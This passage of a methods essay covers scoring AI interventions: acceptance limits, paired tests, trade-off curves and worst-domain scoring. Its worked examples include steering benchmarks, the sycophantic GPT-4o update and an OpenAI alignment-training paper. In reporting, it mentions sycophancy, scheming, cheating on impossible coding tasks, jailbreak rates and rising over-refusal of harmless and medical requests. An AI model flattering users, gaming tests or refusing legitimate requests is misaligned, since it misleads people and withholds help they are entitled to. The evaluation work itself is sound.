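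To avoid the worst cases, Yang and colleagues calculate retention only for methods that gain at least 0.1 in English. Without this rule, their control, a direction built from randomly sorted examples, would have a retention of 1.04, because it gained 0.027 in English and 0.028 elsewhere. But the exact cut-off matters. A method called PCA was excluded because it gained 0.096 in English. It gained 0.143 elsewhere, so with a cut-off of 0.09 it would have ranked first with a retention of 1.49.

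The choice of strength also introduces a small bias. AxBench picks the strength on half of its test instructions and reports results on the other half. SteerScope picks it on the full set of English test prompts, which the paper acknowledges may make the results somewhat optimistic. If this inflates the gain in English, retention looks slightly lower than it is. Because the composite score is used to choose the strength, it also determines which version of a method the researchers test, and a different formula could select a strength with different side effects.

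### Choosing a formula and justifying its weights

The homework company can apply all these formulas to its two versions. The original assistant corrects 40% of wrong sums and 40% of wrong claims about medicine, and agrees with 95% of pupils who are right. On the same three measures, version A scores 70%, 40% and 95%, and version B scores 70%, 70% and 65%.

| Formula | Version A | Version B | What the number leaves out |
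|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the three scores | 68 | 68 | Which scores are low |
| Harmonic mean of the three scores | 60 | 68 | How far a score fell from the baseline |
| Gain on sums minus loss of agreement | 30 | 0 | How large the gain and the loss each were |
| Gain on sums divided by loss of agreement | Undefined (30/0) | 1 | The size of the target effect |
| Retention on medicine | 0 | 1 | The size of the gain, and all side effects |

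The harmonic mean gives the most surprising result. Researchers use it to penalize damage, yet it favours version B, which contradicts pupils who are right. It penalizes any low score, whether or not the intervention caused it. Version B's three scores are nearly equal, so its 30-point loss of agreement lowers its harmonic mean only slightly. Version A's medicine score, which never improved, lowers its harmonic mean much more.

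Whoever bases a claim on a composite has to justify its weights, and should do so before the test. As with the chemistry cue, one reasonable starting point is how often each situation occurs. Suppose pupils are wrong in 20% of their conversations, half the time about sums and half the time about medicine. The share of conversations that each assistant handles correctly is then

- original: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 95% = 84%
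- version A: 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 95% = 87%
- version B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 65% = 66%

Version B is now clearly worse than the assistant it was meant to replace. The two versions tied on the arithmetic mean of the three tests because two of the tests involve pupils who are wrong. Weighting the tests equally therefore amounts to assuming that pupils are wrong in two thirds of their conversations. Version B would come out ahead only if pupils were wrong more often than that.

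Frequency alone can't justify the weights, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Leaving a wrong painkiller dose uncorrected is far worse than disputing a correct sum. A company that knows its customers can estimate these harms, publish its estimates and show how the ranking changes under different ones. The makers of a public benchmark usually can't, because their readers will use the models for different purposes. They should publish every component of the score on its original scale, with the baseline, so that readers can apply their own weights. If a side effect is so serious that no gain could make up for it, the evaluator should set a limit on it instead of giving it a weight.

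## Setting limits and drawing trade-off curves instead of averaging

The homework company's registered plan has an acceptance limit for each side effect, and no gain can make up for exceeding one. Let $g$ be the smallest gain that counts and $m_k$ the limit on side effect $k$. With "lower" for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the training succeeds if

$$\text{lower}(E_{H_j}) > g \ \text{ for every } j \quad \text{and} \quad \text{lower}(D_k) > -m_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

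The problem that this rule avoids also occurs in drug trials. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that a composite outcome can look favourable even when the drug made its most important component worse. For some diseases, the agency wants a drug to succeed on each of several outcomes separately. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom.

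### Testing one limit

Suppose the company gives the old and new assistants 5,000 harmless requests each. The old one refuses 100 of them (2.0%) and the new one 150 (3.0%), a rise of 1.0 point. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{5000} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{5000}} \approx 0.0031,$$

so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points.

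If the limit is 2 points, the assistant passes, because the whole interval is below 2. If the limit is 1 point, the result is inconclusive, because the true rise could be 0.4 or 1.6 points. A much larger test may help. If the true rise in refusals were 0.5 points, the company would need about 14,000 requests per assistant for an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below 1 point.

The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, recommends the same procedure for showing that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. Researchers set the limit in the protocol and check that the whole 95% interval lies on the right side of it. They must justify the limit on clinical and statistical grounds, and the agency offers no rule that covers every case.

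For a rare behaviour, a limit that sounds strict can be loose. A 2-point limit would let refusals double from 2% to 4%, which is 20,000 more refusals a day if pupils send a million harmless requests a day. The 5-point placeholder in the company's plan would let them more than triple. If each update may be 2 points worse than the one before, refusals could also climb from 2% to 12% in five updates without breaching the limit. The company should therefore also compare each update with a fixed older version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that its own bounds likewise do not constrain small changes that accumulate over repeated rounds.

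Giving both assistants the same 5,000 requests makes the test more precise. Suppose the new assistant refuses 60 requests that the old one answered, and answers 10 that the old one refused. The refusal rate still rises by 1.0 point, but only these 70 disagreements add noise, so the interval shrinks to between 0.7 and 1.3 points. The new assistant would then meet a limit of 1.5 points, which it fails under the unpaired calculation.

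*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. Across 1,707 comparisons, pairing cut the typical number of questions needed to about a quarter. On MMLU, a common exam-style benchmark, an evaluator needs 962 questions to show that accuracy changed by less than 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point, so halving the limit quadruples the number of questions. These numbers assume that compression did not change the model's true accuracy, and any true loss raises them.

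### Why "no significant worsening" is weak evidence

If the company had used only 200 requests per assistant, the same rates would mean 4 refusals and 6 refusals. The interval would run from about −2 to +4 points, which includes zero, so the company could truthfully report "no significant increase in refusals" even though refusals might have tripled. As the FDA guidance notes, failing to reject the hypothesis of no effect does not make that hypothesis true, and the sample may have been too small.

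An increase can also be statistically significant but within the 2-point limit, as it was with 5,000 requests. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, set a tolerance of 10 points between a model's scores in the two languages, and twelve models stayed within it. Paired tests found a significant difference for four of the twelve, but it was never more than 4.8 points.

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a limit in advance, and none released the individual answers a reader would need to check the claim. Singh does not call any of the claims false. A small net change in accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.6 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between them and 8.5% went from wrong to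 right. A limit on overall accuracy allows this even if most of the newly wrong answers concern one topic, so a company that cares about a topic has to set a separate limit for it.

Evaluators who did not set a limit can still report the tightest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the 5,000 requests, that limit is about 1.6 points, which readers can compare with their own tolerance. It rules out only larger effects. One result in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* was close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations, but the paper calls it inconclusive because the data could exclude only effects above 0.43.

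### Many limits at once

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. The company tries the change on a random group of users and releases it only if at least one success measure improves and every "guardrail" measure stays within its limit.

Adding guardrails doesn't make it easier for a harmful change to slip through. If a change breaches one limit, it has to pass that test by luck, and the chance of this stays at the usual 5% or less however many other tests there are. The cost falls on good changes, as it does when an intervention has to succeed in every held-out domain. With ten independent tests at 80% each, the chance that a harmless change passes them all is

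$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107.$$

Nearly nine out of ten harmless changes would therefore fail at least one limit. The homework company's plan has six conditions, so with tests of this size, a good version would meet all six only 26% of the time if the results were independent. Side effects often move together, which would raise that figure, but the company can't count on it.

Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable risk of missing a good change by the number of conditions. For an 80% chance of success with ten guardrails and one success measure, each test may miss a good change only 20%/11, or 1.8%, of the time. That takes slightly more than twice as many prompts per test. The FDA rejects the less demanding solution of relaxing the error rate of each test, and advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two outcomes. A developer with a dozen side-effect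 measures should probably keep hard limits for the few that would stop a release, and report the others with their intervals.

Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any measure gets significantly worse, even within its limit. This condition suits AI evaluations less well, because almost any worsening is significant in a large enough test. The rise in refusals from 2.0% to 3.0% would pass a 2-point guardrail but fail this condition. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* makes this point about its own data, more than 11,000 paired trials, where an effect far too small to matter would still be detected. For a developer who can easily generate prompts, a significant worsening within the limit is a reason to look closer rather than an automatic veto.

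### FaithSteer-BENCH

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies limits to activation steering. It fixes one steering strength for each method and model using separate calibration data, then puts the steered model through three gates. All the tests are multiple-choice.

1. *Control.* The model must give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15 from the unsteered model. Its accuracy on the target behaviour must also rise by at least 5 points, without varying too much.
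2. *Ability.* Average accuracy on four general tests may fall by at most 2 points.
3. *Robustness.* The probability of the target answer must keep at least 80% of its normal value in the worst of six altered conditions. These include a Chinese translation, a role-playing preamble and questions encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits.

The main comparison uses two methods to steer four models towards refusal. CAA gets its steering direction by averaging the differences between paired activations, and ITI gets its direction from a trained classifier.

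| Model and method | Probability of target answer, before and after steering | Change in ability, points | Mean share kept | Worst share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.3 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B, CAA | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.0 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.8 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
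| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.3 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.3 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.3 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

All eight fail the first gate. The four with CAA pass the second, and only CAA on Gemma passes the third. Ding and colleagues run every gate even after a failure, because reporting only that all eight failed would hide the clear difference in lost ability between CAA and ITI.

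The one robustness pass, CAA on Gemma, was due to a low starting score. With two answer options, guessing gives about 0.5, and all eight combinations scored between 0.46 and 0.51 under Base64. CAA on Gemma passed because it fell from only 0.58 to 0.48, a ratio of 0.83. CAA on Llama-2-7B ended slightly higher, at 0.51, but failed because it had started at 0.77. Measuring retention as earlier sections do, by comparing gains, would require the unsteered model's score in each altered condition, and the stress-test tables list only steered models. Without that baseline, it is also unclear whether the steering stopped working or the models couldn't read Base64.

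The second gate averages losses across tests. CAA on Qwen passes with a mean loss of 1.8 points, but it lost 4 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and would have failed a 2-point limit applied to each test separately. The gates also compare point estimates with the thresholds and ignore the intervals around those estimates. The refusal accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions, so the required 5-point gain would be two or three questions. Ding and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the spread of results on development data, which is a reasonable way to tell methods apart but a poor guide to how much damage a user would accept.

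### Scoring by the worst domain

Every mean in the table is above 0.80, so if the third gate used the mean, all eight combinations would pass instead of one. For ITI on Llama-2-13B, a gain under the role-playing preamble (1.17) helps offset the drop under Base64 (0.65).

Worst-domain scoring prevents this by taking the smallest effect over all held-out domains as the result:

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \min_j E_{H_j}.$$

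It suits cases where someone can choose the domain, such as when an attacker picks a jailbreak or a user adds a cue that brings back suppressed behaviour. It also prevents the evaluator from improving the score by adding easy domains.

But the smallest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose the homework company's training raises the correction rate from 40% to 60% in every subject, so the true worst gain is 20 points. The table shows the worst gain the company would measure on average.

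| Subjects tested | 100 conversations per subject and model | 400 conversations per subject and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 | 15 |

With ten subjects and 100 conversations, a uniformly good assistant would on average appear to miss a 10-point requirement in at least one subject. A subject with far fewer conversations than the others will often determine the score just because its estimate is the noisiest.

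The company should therefore fix the list of subjects and a minimum number of conversations in advance, and test every subject on about the same number. It should then retest the worst subject on new conversations, because the first estimate is probably too pessimistic. A low quantile of the subjects' scores is a less strict alternative to the minimum score. Ding and colleagues use a fixed quantile over several datasets to choose the steering strength, but not for the final verdict.

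### Trade-off curves and dominance

Testing a method at a single steering strength can also make it look worse than it is. The formal rule in *FaithSteer-BENCH* selects the strength that gives the most control, without accounting for lost ability, so ITI might have passed the second gate at a lower strength. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that one setting doesn't capture the whole trade-off.

To draw a trade-off curve, the evaluator runs the intervention at several strengths and plots the target effect against the side effect. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, the homework company varies the share of correction examples in its training data.

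| Share of correction examples | Gain on medicine, points | Change in agreement with pupils who are right, points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +12 | −1 |
| 30% | +20 | −4 |
| 50% | +18 | −9 |
| 80% | +30 | −15 |

The 30% version *dominates* the 50% version: it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The company can therefore drop the 50% version without deciding how much agreement matters. None of the other three dominates another, so they form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them requires a value judgement. One way to make that judgement is to set limits. If the company requires a gain of at least 10 points and accepts a loss of up to 5, the first two versions qualify, ignoring the intervals.

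Azarbal and colleagues compared methods this way in their experiments on selective generalization. In the medical-advice experiment, which used Qwen3-8B, they had only about 300 examples of generally good behaviour for keeping the harm out of other subjects. One axis shows how often the model gave harmful medical answers, which was the wanted effect in this set-up. The other shows how often it answered broad questions acceptably. With the KL penalty, training minimizes

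$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from its original answers on the 300 prompts. Every value of $\beta$ produces a different trained model and so a different point on the curve.

All the methods traded some task learning for less spread of harm. Mixing the 300 good examples into the training data did not stop the harm from spreading. In the two experiments taken together, giving such examples enough weight to stop the spread made the model learn its task less well. The KL penalty gave better trade-offs than mixing. Part of that advantage may come from the data, since the group later said that some of the "good" answers were good only compared with worse ones, and mixing trains the model directly on those answers while the KL penalty does not.

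The plots also show some limits of such curves. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that conflicts with the good examples, has no obvious setting to vary, so it appears as a single point. Longer training with the KL penalty gave a better trade-off, so a comparison is fair only if the methods get similar amounts of training. In the experiment on greatest common divisors, the 95% intervals were wide, so a point that seems to dominate another may do so only by chance.

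### Limits built into the intervention

Developers can also use limits while they build an intervention. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, start from steering directions for traits such as power-seeking or corrigibility, the willingness to accept human correction. Adding such a direction often makes a model easier to jailbreak. Their method, CAST, looks for the part of the direction $v$ that does this damage and removes it. It learns a unit vector $r$ by solving

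$$\min_r L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{refusal}} \le \varepsilon_f, \qquad v^* = v - (r \cdot v)\,r.$$

The first limit caps how much the steering effect may change, and the second caps extra refusals of harmless requests. The algorithm sets the weight on each limit automatically, raising it while the direction exceeds the limit and lowering it once the direction is within the limit.

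On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary steering raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the rate for the worst combination of attack and behaviour from 4.7% to 51.2%. An older remedy, which removes a known "refusal direction", lowered the average to 10.8% but left the worst case at 51.4%. CAST lowered the average to 2.3% and the worst case to 8.3%.

Li and Kasneci then removed the limits one at a time while steering Llama towards corrigibility. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the steering effect is on a scale from 0 to 10.

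| Version | Successful jailbreaks, points | Steering effect | False refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| CAST with both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without limits, the optimizer made the model safe by training it to refuse half of all harmless requests. An evaluation that scored only jailbreaks would have ranked this version first.

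On these numbers, CAST with both limits dominates the original steering, but another table in the paper weakens that conclusion. In that table, which covers 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, the original direction reduces false refusals by 5.6 points and CAST by only 1.8. If those figures are the right ones, CAST doesn't dominate, but it is still an excellent trade because it gives up a little on false refusals for a very large gain in safety.

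A limit set in training may also not hold in testing. Li and Kasneci set the tolerance for extra false refusals to zero, but training measures these refusals through the probability of words such as "cannot" near the start of an answer. In the tests, the false refusal rate was up to 3.2 points higher than the unsteered model's. They set the other limit, on lost steering effect, to the smallest value that brought safety back close to normal. That is a sensible way to choose a training limit, but the limit for accepting an intervention has to come from what users can tolerate.

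### What a curve leaves undecided

Dominance rules out very few options. In the table above, the version with neither limit survives because its jailbreak success rate is 0.03 points lower than that of the version without a limit on lost effect, even though its refusal rate on harmless requests is about 40 points higher. Nobody would want this version, and the 0.03-point difference is surely noise, but the definition of dominance ignores the size of a difference. Evaluators can partly fix this by treating differences below a stated size as ties.

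The more measures there are, the less often one intervention beats another on all of them. If two interventions differ at random on two independent measures, one beats the other on both half the time. With twelve measures, one beats the other on all twelve about once in 2,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues could compare steering with prompting on a two-dimensional plot only because they had first pooled eleven side effects into one number, which again requires choosing weights. A developer can instead set limits on most of the measures and draw the trade-off curve for the two that matter most.

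The company also has to choose which point on the curve to use. It should do this on development data, as with any tuning choice, and then test the chosen version against its limits on new prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how these rules perform when an important measure is missing. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Late on 27 April it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

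OpenAI did have tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It tracked hallucination and deception mainly to follow progress. Because OpenAI set no limit on sycophancy, the update would have passed a rule that required meeting every limit. It would also have passed on an average, perhaps with a higher score than it deserved, because users' approval was one of the signals in its favour. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the sycophancy was probably inflating the measure of success. In its first statement, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

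The only warning was the expert testers' unease, some of it about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call". The metrics understandably outweighed the testers' unease, since a vague feeling can't breach a numerical limit. A better rule would let testers pause a release until someone has turned their complaint into a test. Here, a few hundred conversations in which a user proposes something unwise would probably have been enough. Pausing would have delayed the update by days, and OpenAI expected it to be a fairly subtle change to a product that about 500 million people used every week.

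OpenAI has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgement and the trial with users looks good. Judgement matters because no limit on an existing score would have caught the goblin metaphors in its later models. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and might let volunteers try some updates early. Neither of its two accounts gives a numerical limit, so outsiders can't check whether a later release should have been blocked.

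## Reporting gains and losses across many evaluations

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. Just over a year later, it had to summarize a training method's results on 53 outside evaluations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published in June 2026 by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at the company, reports gains on most of them and losses on a few. These results support several quite different headlines.

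### The design

The researchers asked whether rewarding good behaviour in realistic conversations makes a model behave better in general, much as training it on bad behaviour in a narrow area can make it behave worse in general. They described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model combined traits with domains to write difficult conversations, each with its own marking criteria. In one, a user is drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. In a good answer, the assistant withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another citation.

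They then ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model with the same amount of compute, so extra training alone can't explain a difference between the two runs. The baseline run used OpenAI's standard training mix, and the other replaced 5% of that mix with the new conversations. On fresh conversations of the same kind, which count as the training domain, the baseline averaged 0.406 and the trait-trained model averaged 0.607.

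Three further runs help narrow down the cause. In the first, the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the 5%, and scores on health and mental-health tests still rose by similar amounts. In the second, they used only health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with a mean gain of 11.3 points, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The third run kept all the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not significantly improve scores on any of ten evaluations, seven of which had improved in the main run. The gains therefore depended on what the researchers rewarded, not on the conversations alone. In OpenAI's midtraining study, by contrast, the control did about as well as the intended training.

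The health-only run is good evidence that the effect carries over to new topics and formats. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of misconduct, because a model that learns not to bluff about medicine may be learning the same honesty that a test of cheating measures. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis. Their error bars cover variation between test items but not between training runs. This is somewhat less of a concern because a model trained separately with ordinary rewards was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline on all ten tests.

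### Counts against averages

| Summary of the 53 outside evaluations | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score than the baseline | 44 | The size of each change, and whether chance could explain it |
| Mean change | +9.1 points | How gains and losses are spread |
| Significant gains | 30 | Real gains that a small test missed |
| Significant regressions | 3 | Which behaviours got worse, and by how much |

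The paper's abstract leads with the first row, which it reports as an improvement on over 80% of the evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary for OpenAI's alignment blog also gives the figure of 44 out of 53, but doesn't mention the three regressions or a rise in refusals. The paper's main text includes all four rows.

"Better on 44 of 53 evaluations" is the most favorable way to summarize the results. After correction for false discoveries, 14 of those 44 gains were not significant, and neither were 6 of the 9 results that did not improve. So 20 of the 53 evaluations are unresolved, and there may be real harm on some of them.

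The mean counts every point equally, but a point doesn't represent the same improvement on every test. In the health-only run, the score on a set of questions about alignment rose from 0.940 to 0.983, a gain of 4.3 points that closed about 70% of the gap to a perfect score. The gain on impossible coding tasks was six times as large in points, but the model still scored only 0.400. It would also be a mistake to divide the mean gain outside the training domain (9.1 points) by the gain inside it (20.1 points) and report a retention of 0.45. The two figures come from different tests with different scoring, so their ratio doesn't measure how much of the effect survived.

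The main text and appendices don't identify the three evaluations that got significantly worse or report the size of the losses. Given the published mean, those losses could be almost any size. The three lost about 6 points each if the other 50 evaluations gained 10 points on average, but about 23 each if the other 50 gained 11. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method would want this information more than any other figure in the paper, and a three-row table would be enough to report it. The paper also doesn't identify the one evaluation that got significantly worse in the health-only run.

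One of the three regressions could be due to chance. With 33 significant changes and the usual 5% false discovery rate, one or two would be false on average, and a false finding is about as likely to be a loss as a gain. The three are therefore worth retesting on new prompts, but a paper that reports the 30 gains should still list every significant regression in the same paragraph, with its size and confidence interval.

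### Refusals as side effect and rival explanation

More refusals can raise many alignment scores without improving a model's judgement, because a model that refuses a request can't lie, cheat or give dangerous advice in answering it. They can also annoy people who made reasonable requests. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a model to classify responses as refusals, partial refusals or ordinary answers. On the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate was 13.2% for the baseline and 23.9% for the trait-trained model. In representative everyday chat, it was 1.5% for the baseline and 2.7% for the trait-trained model.

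The paper points out that refusals rose much less in everyday chat, by 1.2 percentage points compared with 10.7, and takes this as a sign that the model has not become prone to refusing in all contexts. But both rates grew by a factor of about 1.8, which is roughly what one would expect if the model had become more cautious everywhere and met few delicate requests in ordinary chat. The paper does call the everyday increase meaningful, and it amounts to one extra refusal in about 83 conversations. However, the paper sets no limit for how large an increase is acceptable. A limit of 2 points would probably allow this one, but a limit of 1 point would not.

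An appendix breaks the refusals down by test. The last column gives the change in score, in points, on cases where neither model refused.

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Change where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the model | 7.0% | 40.0% | +12.6 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +7.2 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.2 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 13.5% | 24.1% | +1.6 |
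| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.3 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +7.8 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +21.8 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals rose mostly where caution may be appropriate. That is plausible for deceptive use of tools, where declining can be right. It is less convincing for medical questions, where the refusal rate rose twelvefold and a refusal may leave someone without information they need. The result is oddest on the test of emotional reliance, where the trait-trained model refused 40% of the time and still got a perfect overall score of 1.000. The refusals must have earned full marks, though a lonely user might rate them lower.

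### The check on cases that neither model refused

To see whether refusals explain the gains, the researchers compared the models only on cases where both gave an ordinary answer. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11.0 points on average. But seven of these evaluations test the trained traits themselves, and the mean gain on those was 19.9 points. The model did better on 12 of the other 13, where the mean gain was 6.1 points. The impossible coding tasks account for over a quarter of that smaller gain.

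Refusals don't explain the 21.8-point gain on the coding tasks, where they became rarer. But they may explain much of the improvement on some other tests. In a separate analysis of whether a second model can detect misconduct from the model's written reasoning, the misconduct rate on the scheming test was 68.0% for the baseline and 39.4% for the trait-trained model. Where neither the baseline nor the trait-trained model refused, the scheming score barely changed, from 0.549 to 0.551. If the two analyses used the same answers and scoring, almost all of the improvement came from cases where at least one of these two models refused.

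The check can also mislead because training affects which cases remain in it. Suppose the old homework assistant answers a delicate question well half the time and badly half the time. The new one also answers well half the time, but refuses the other half instead of answering badly. In the cases where neither assistant refuses, the new one scores 100% and the old one 50%. The check would show a gain of 50 points "not due to refusals", although refusals produced all of it. Giving both assistants the same questions doesn't help, because refusals still remove the new one's bad answers from the comparison.

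The figures for emotional reliance fit this pattern. Refusals rose by 33 points, and the score on the remaining cases rose from 0.874 to 1.000. The figures don't prove the pattern, because the model may also have given better answers. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, if the new model refuses the requests on which its answers would have improved most.

It is safer to keep every case and report three outcomes. Here are invented figures for 1,000 delicate requests to the homework assistant.

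| Outcome | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 500 | 520 |
| Bad answer | 400 | 180 |
| Refusal | 100 | 300 |

The score rises by 22 points, from 60% to 82%, if refusals count as successes, by 2 points if they count as failures, and by about 19 points if they are left out. The company should choose one of these rules in advance for its main result. It should also print the table, which clearly shows that the new assistant gives many fewer bad answers but hardly any more good ones.

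Answers that a scoring program can't read raise the same problem. Gringras handled them in two ways borrowed from medical trials, either counting them as failures or excluding them. In one set-up, where Gemini 3 Pro worked in a loop of reasoning steps and simple tools, its safety score fell by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as failures and rose by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

### Real conversations and general abilities

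Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT traffic, processed to protect users' privacy, which partly addresses the concern that the model merely recognized the tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16, so the improvement is not confined to staged scenarios. However, the mean gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, while the published averages imply a mean gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37.

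The method's mean gain on real data was 3.6 points, about a third of its mean gain on the other evaluations. The counts alone would give the opposite impression, because 88% of the real-data evaluations improved, compared with 81% of the rest. The mean gain may be smaller because models rarely misbehave in ordinary conversations, which leaves less to improve. Staged tests may also exaggerate the benefit. In either case, 3.6 points is the better figure to report for a claim about what users will notice.

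The researchers also checked four general abilities.

| Test | Change, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Following instructions | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The paper summarizes this as no evidence of lost ability. The science and software results support a stronger claim, because their intervals exclude any loss. The evidence on following instructions is weaker. With an acceptance limit of 2 points, the result would be inconclusive, and a loss of 3.5 points would be about a fifth of the baseline's score of 16.4%. The gain in software engineering is surprisingly large for a change to 5% of the data that had little to do with programming. It may be a side effect of the change, or the two training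 runs may have differed by chance. Repeating both runs would settle this and make the alignment results more secure.

### Is pooling justified?

A mean over 53 evaluations is easiest to defend if the evaluations measure roughly the same thing. Jagadeesh and colleagues examined this by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated how similar the two rankings of the models were, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.107, which is weak but well above the range expected by chance (−0.019 to 0.029). It fell to 0.063 after they removed the part that general ability could explain.

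A weak correlation is less damaging to an average than it looks. Psychologists have a standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ tests with mean correlation $\bar r$:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

With 33 tests and a correlation of 0.107, the formula gives a respectable reliability of about 0.80. With four tests, it gives 0.32. These figures are rough because the formula treats the tests as interchangeable measures of one quality, and the data cover only 13 models from a single company. Still, the figures show why an average over dozens of loosely related tests can be a fair measure of whatever the tests have in common.

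The mean remains a poor guide to any single test. When the researchers predicted the models' ranking on each evaluation from the main pattern in all the others, the predictions correlated with the real rankings at 0.288 on average, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Even two public tests of the same behaviour, reward hacking, did not correlate strongly (EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks). So the mean of 9.1 points can support the claim that this training tends to improve alignment scores, but not that it has no serious side effects.

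The choice of tests also affects the total number of wins. One chart of the health-only run shows three versions of a test for cheating in code. If each version counts separately, one improvement adds three wins. Evaluators can instead group related tests into families, average the results within each family, and count families, provided they decide on the families before seeing the results.

### The scaffolding study

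Gringras argues for reporting each result separately. He analyzes 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Each model answers directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work by adding reasoning steps, a critic or a division of labour. A scaffold doesn't change the model itself, but it presents the same scoring problem as an intervention.

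The map-reduce scaffold has the model split a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the answers. On the sycophancy benchmark, it raised the share of non-sycophantic answers across all models by 0.4 points, which was not significant. But Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company using Opus would have missed the drop in its model's score if it had looked only at the pooled result.

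Pooling scores across benchmarks can also hide a large loss on one of them. With the critic scaffold, the overall safety score fell by 0.8 points, within the registered limit of ±2 points. The score on the bias benchmark fell by about 7.6 points, but gains on truthfulness and sycophancy offset most of that loss in the overall score.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a composite safety score would be for comparing models. The measure he used, the generalizability coefficient, is

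$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variation due to lasting differences between models and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variation due to the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. If $G$ is 1, other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind would rank the models the same way. If it is 0, the ranking is an accident of the selection.

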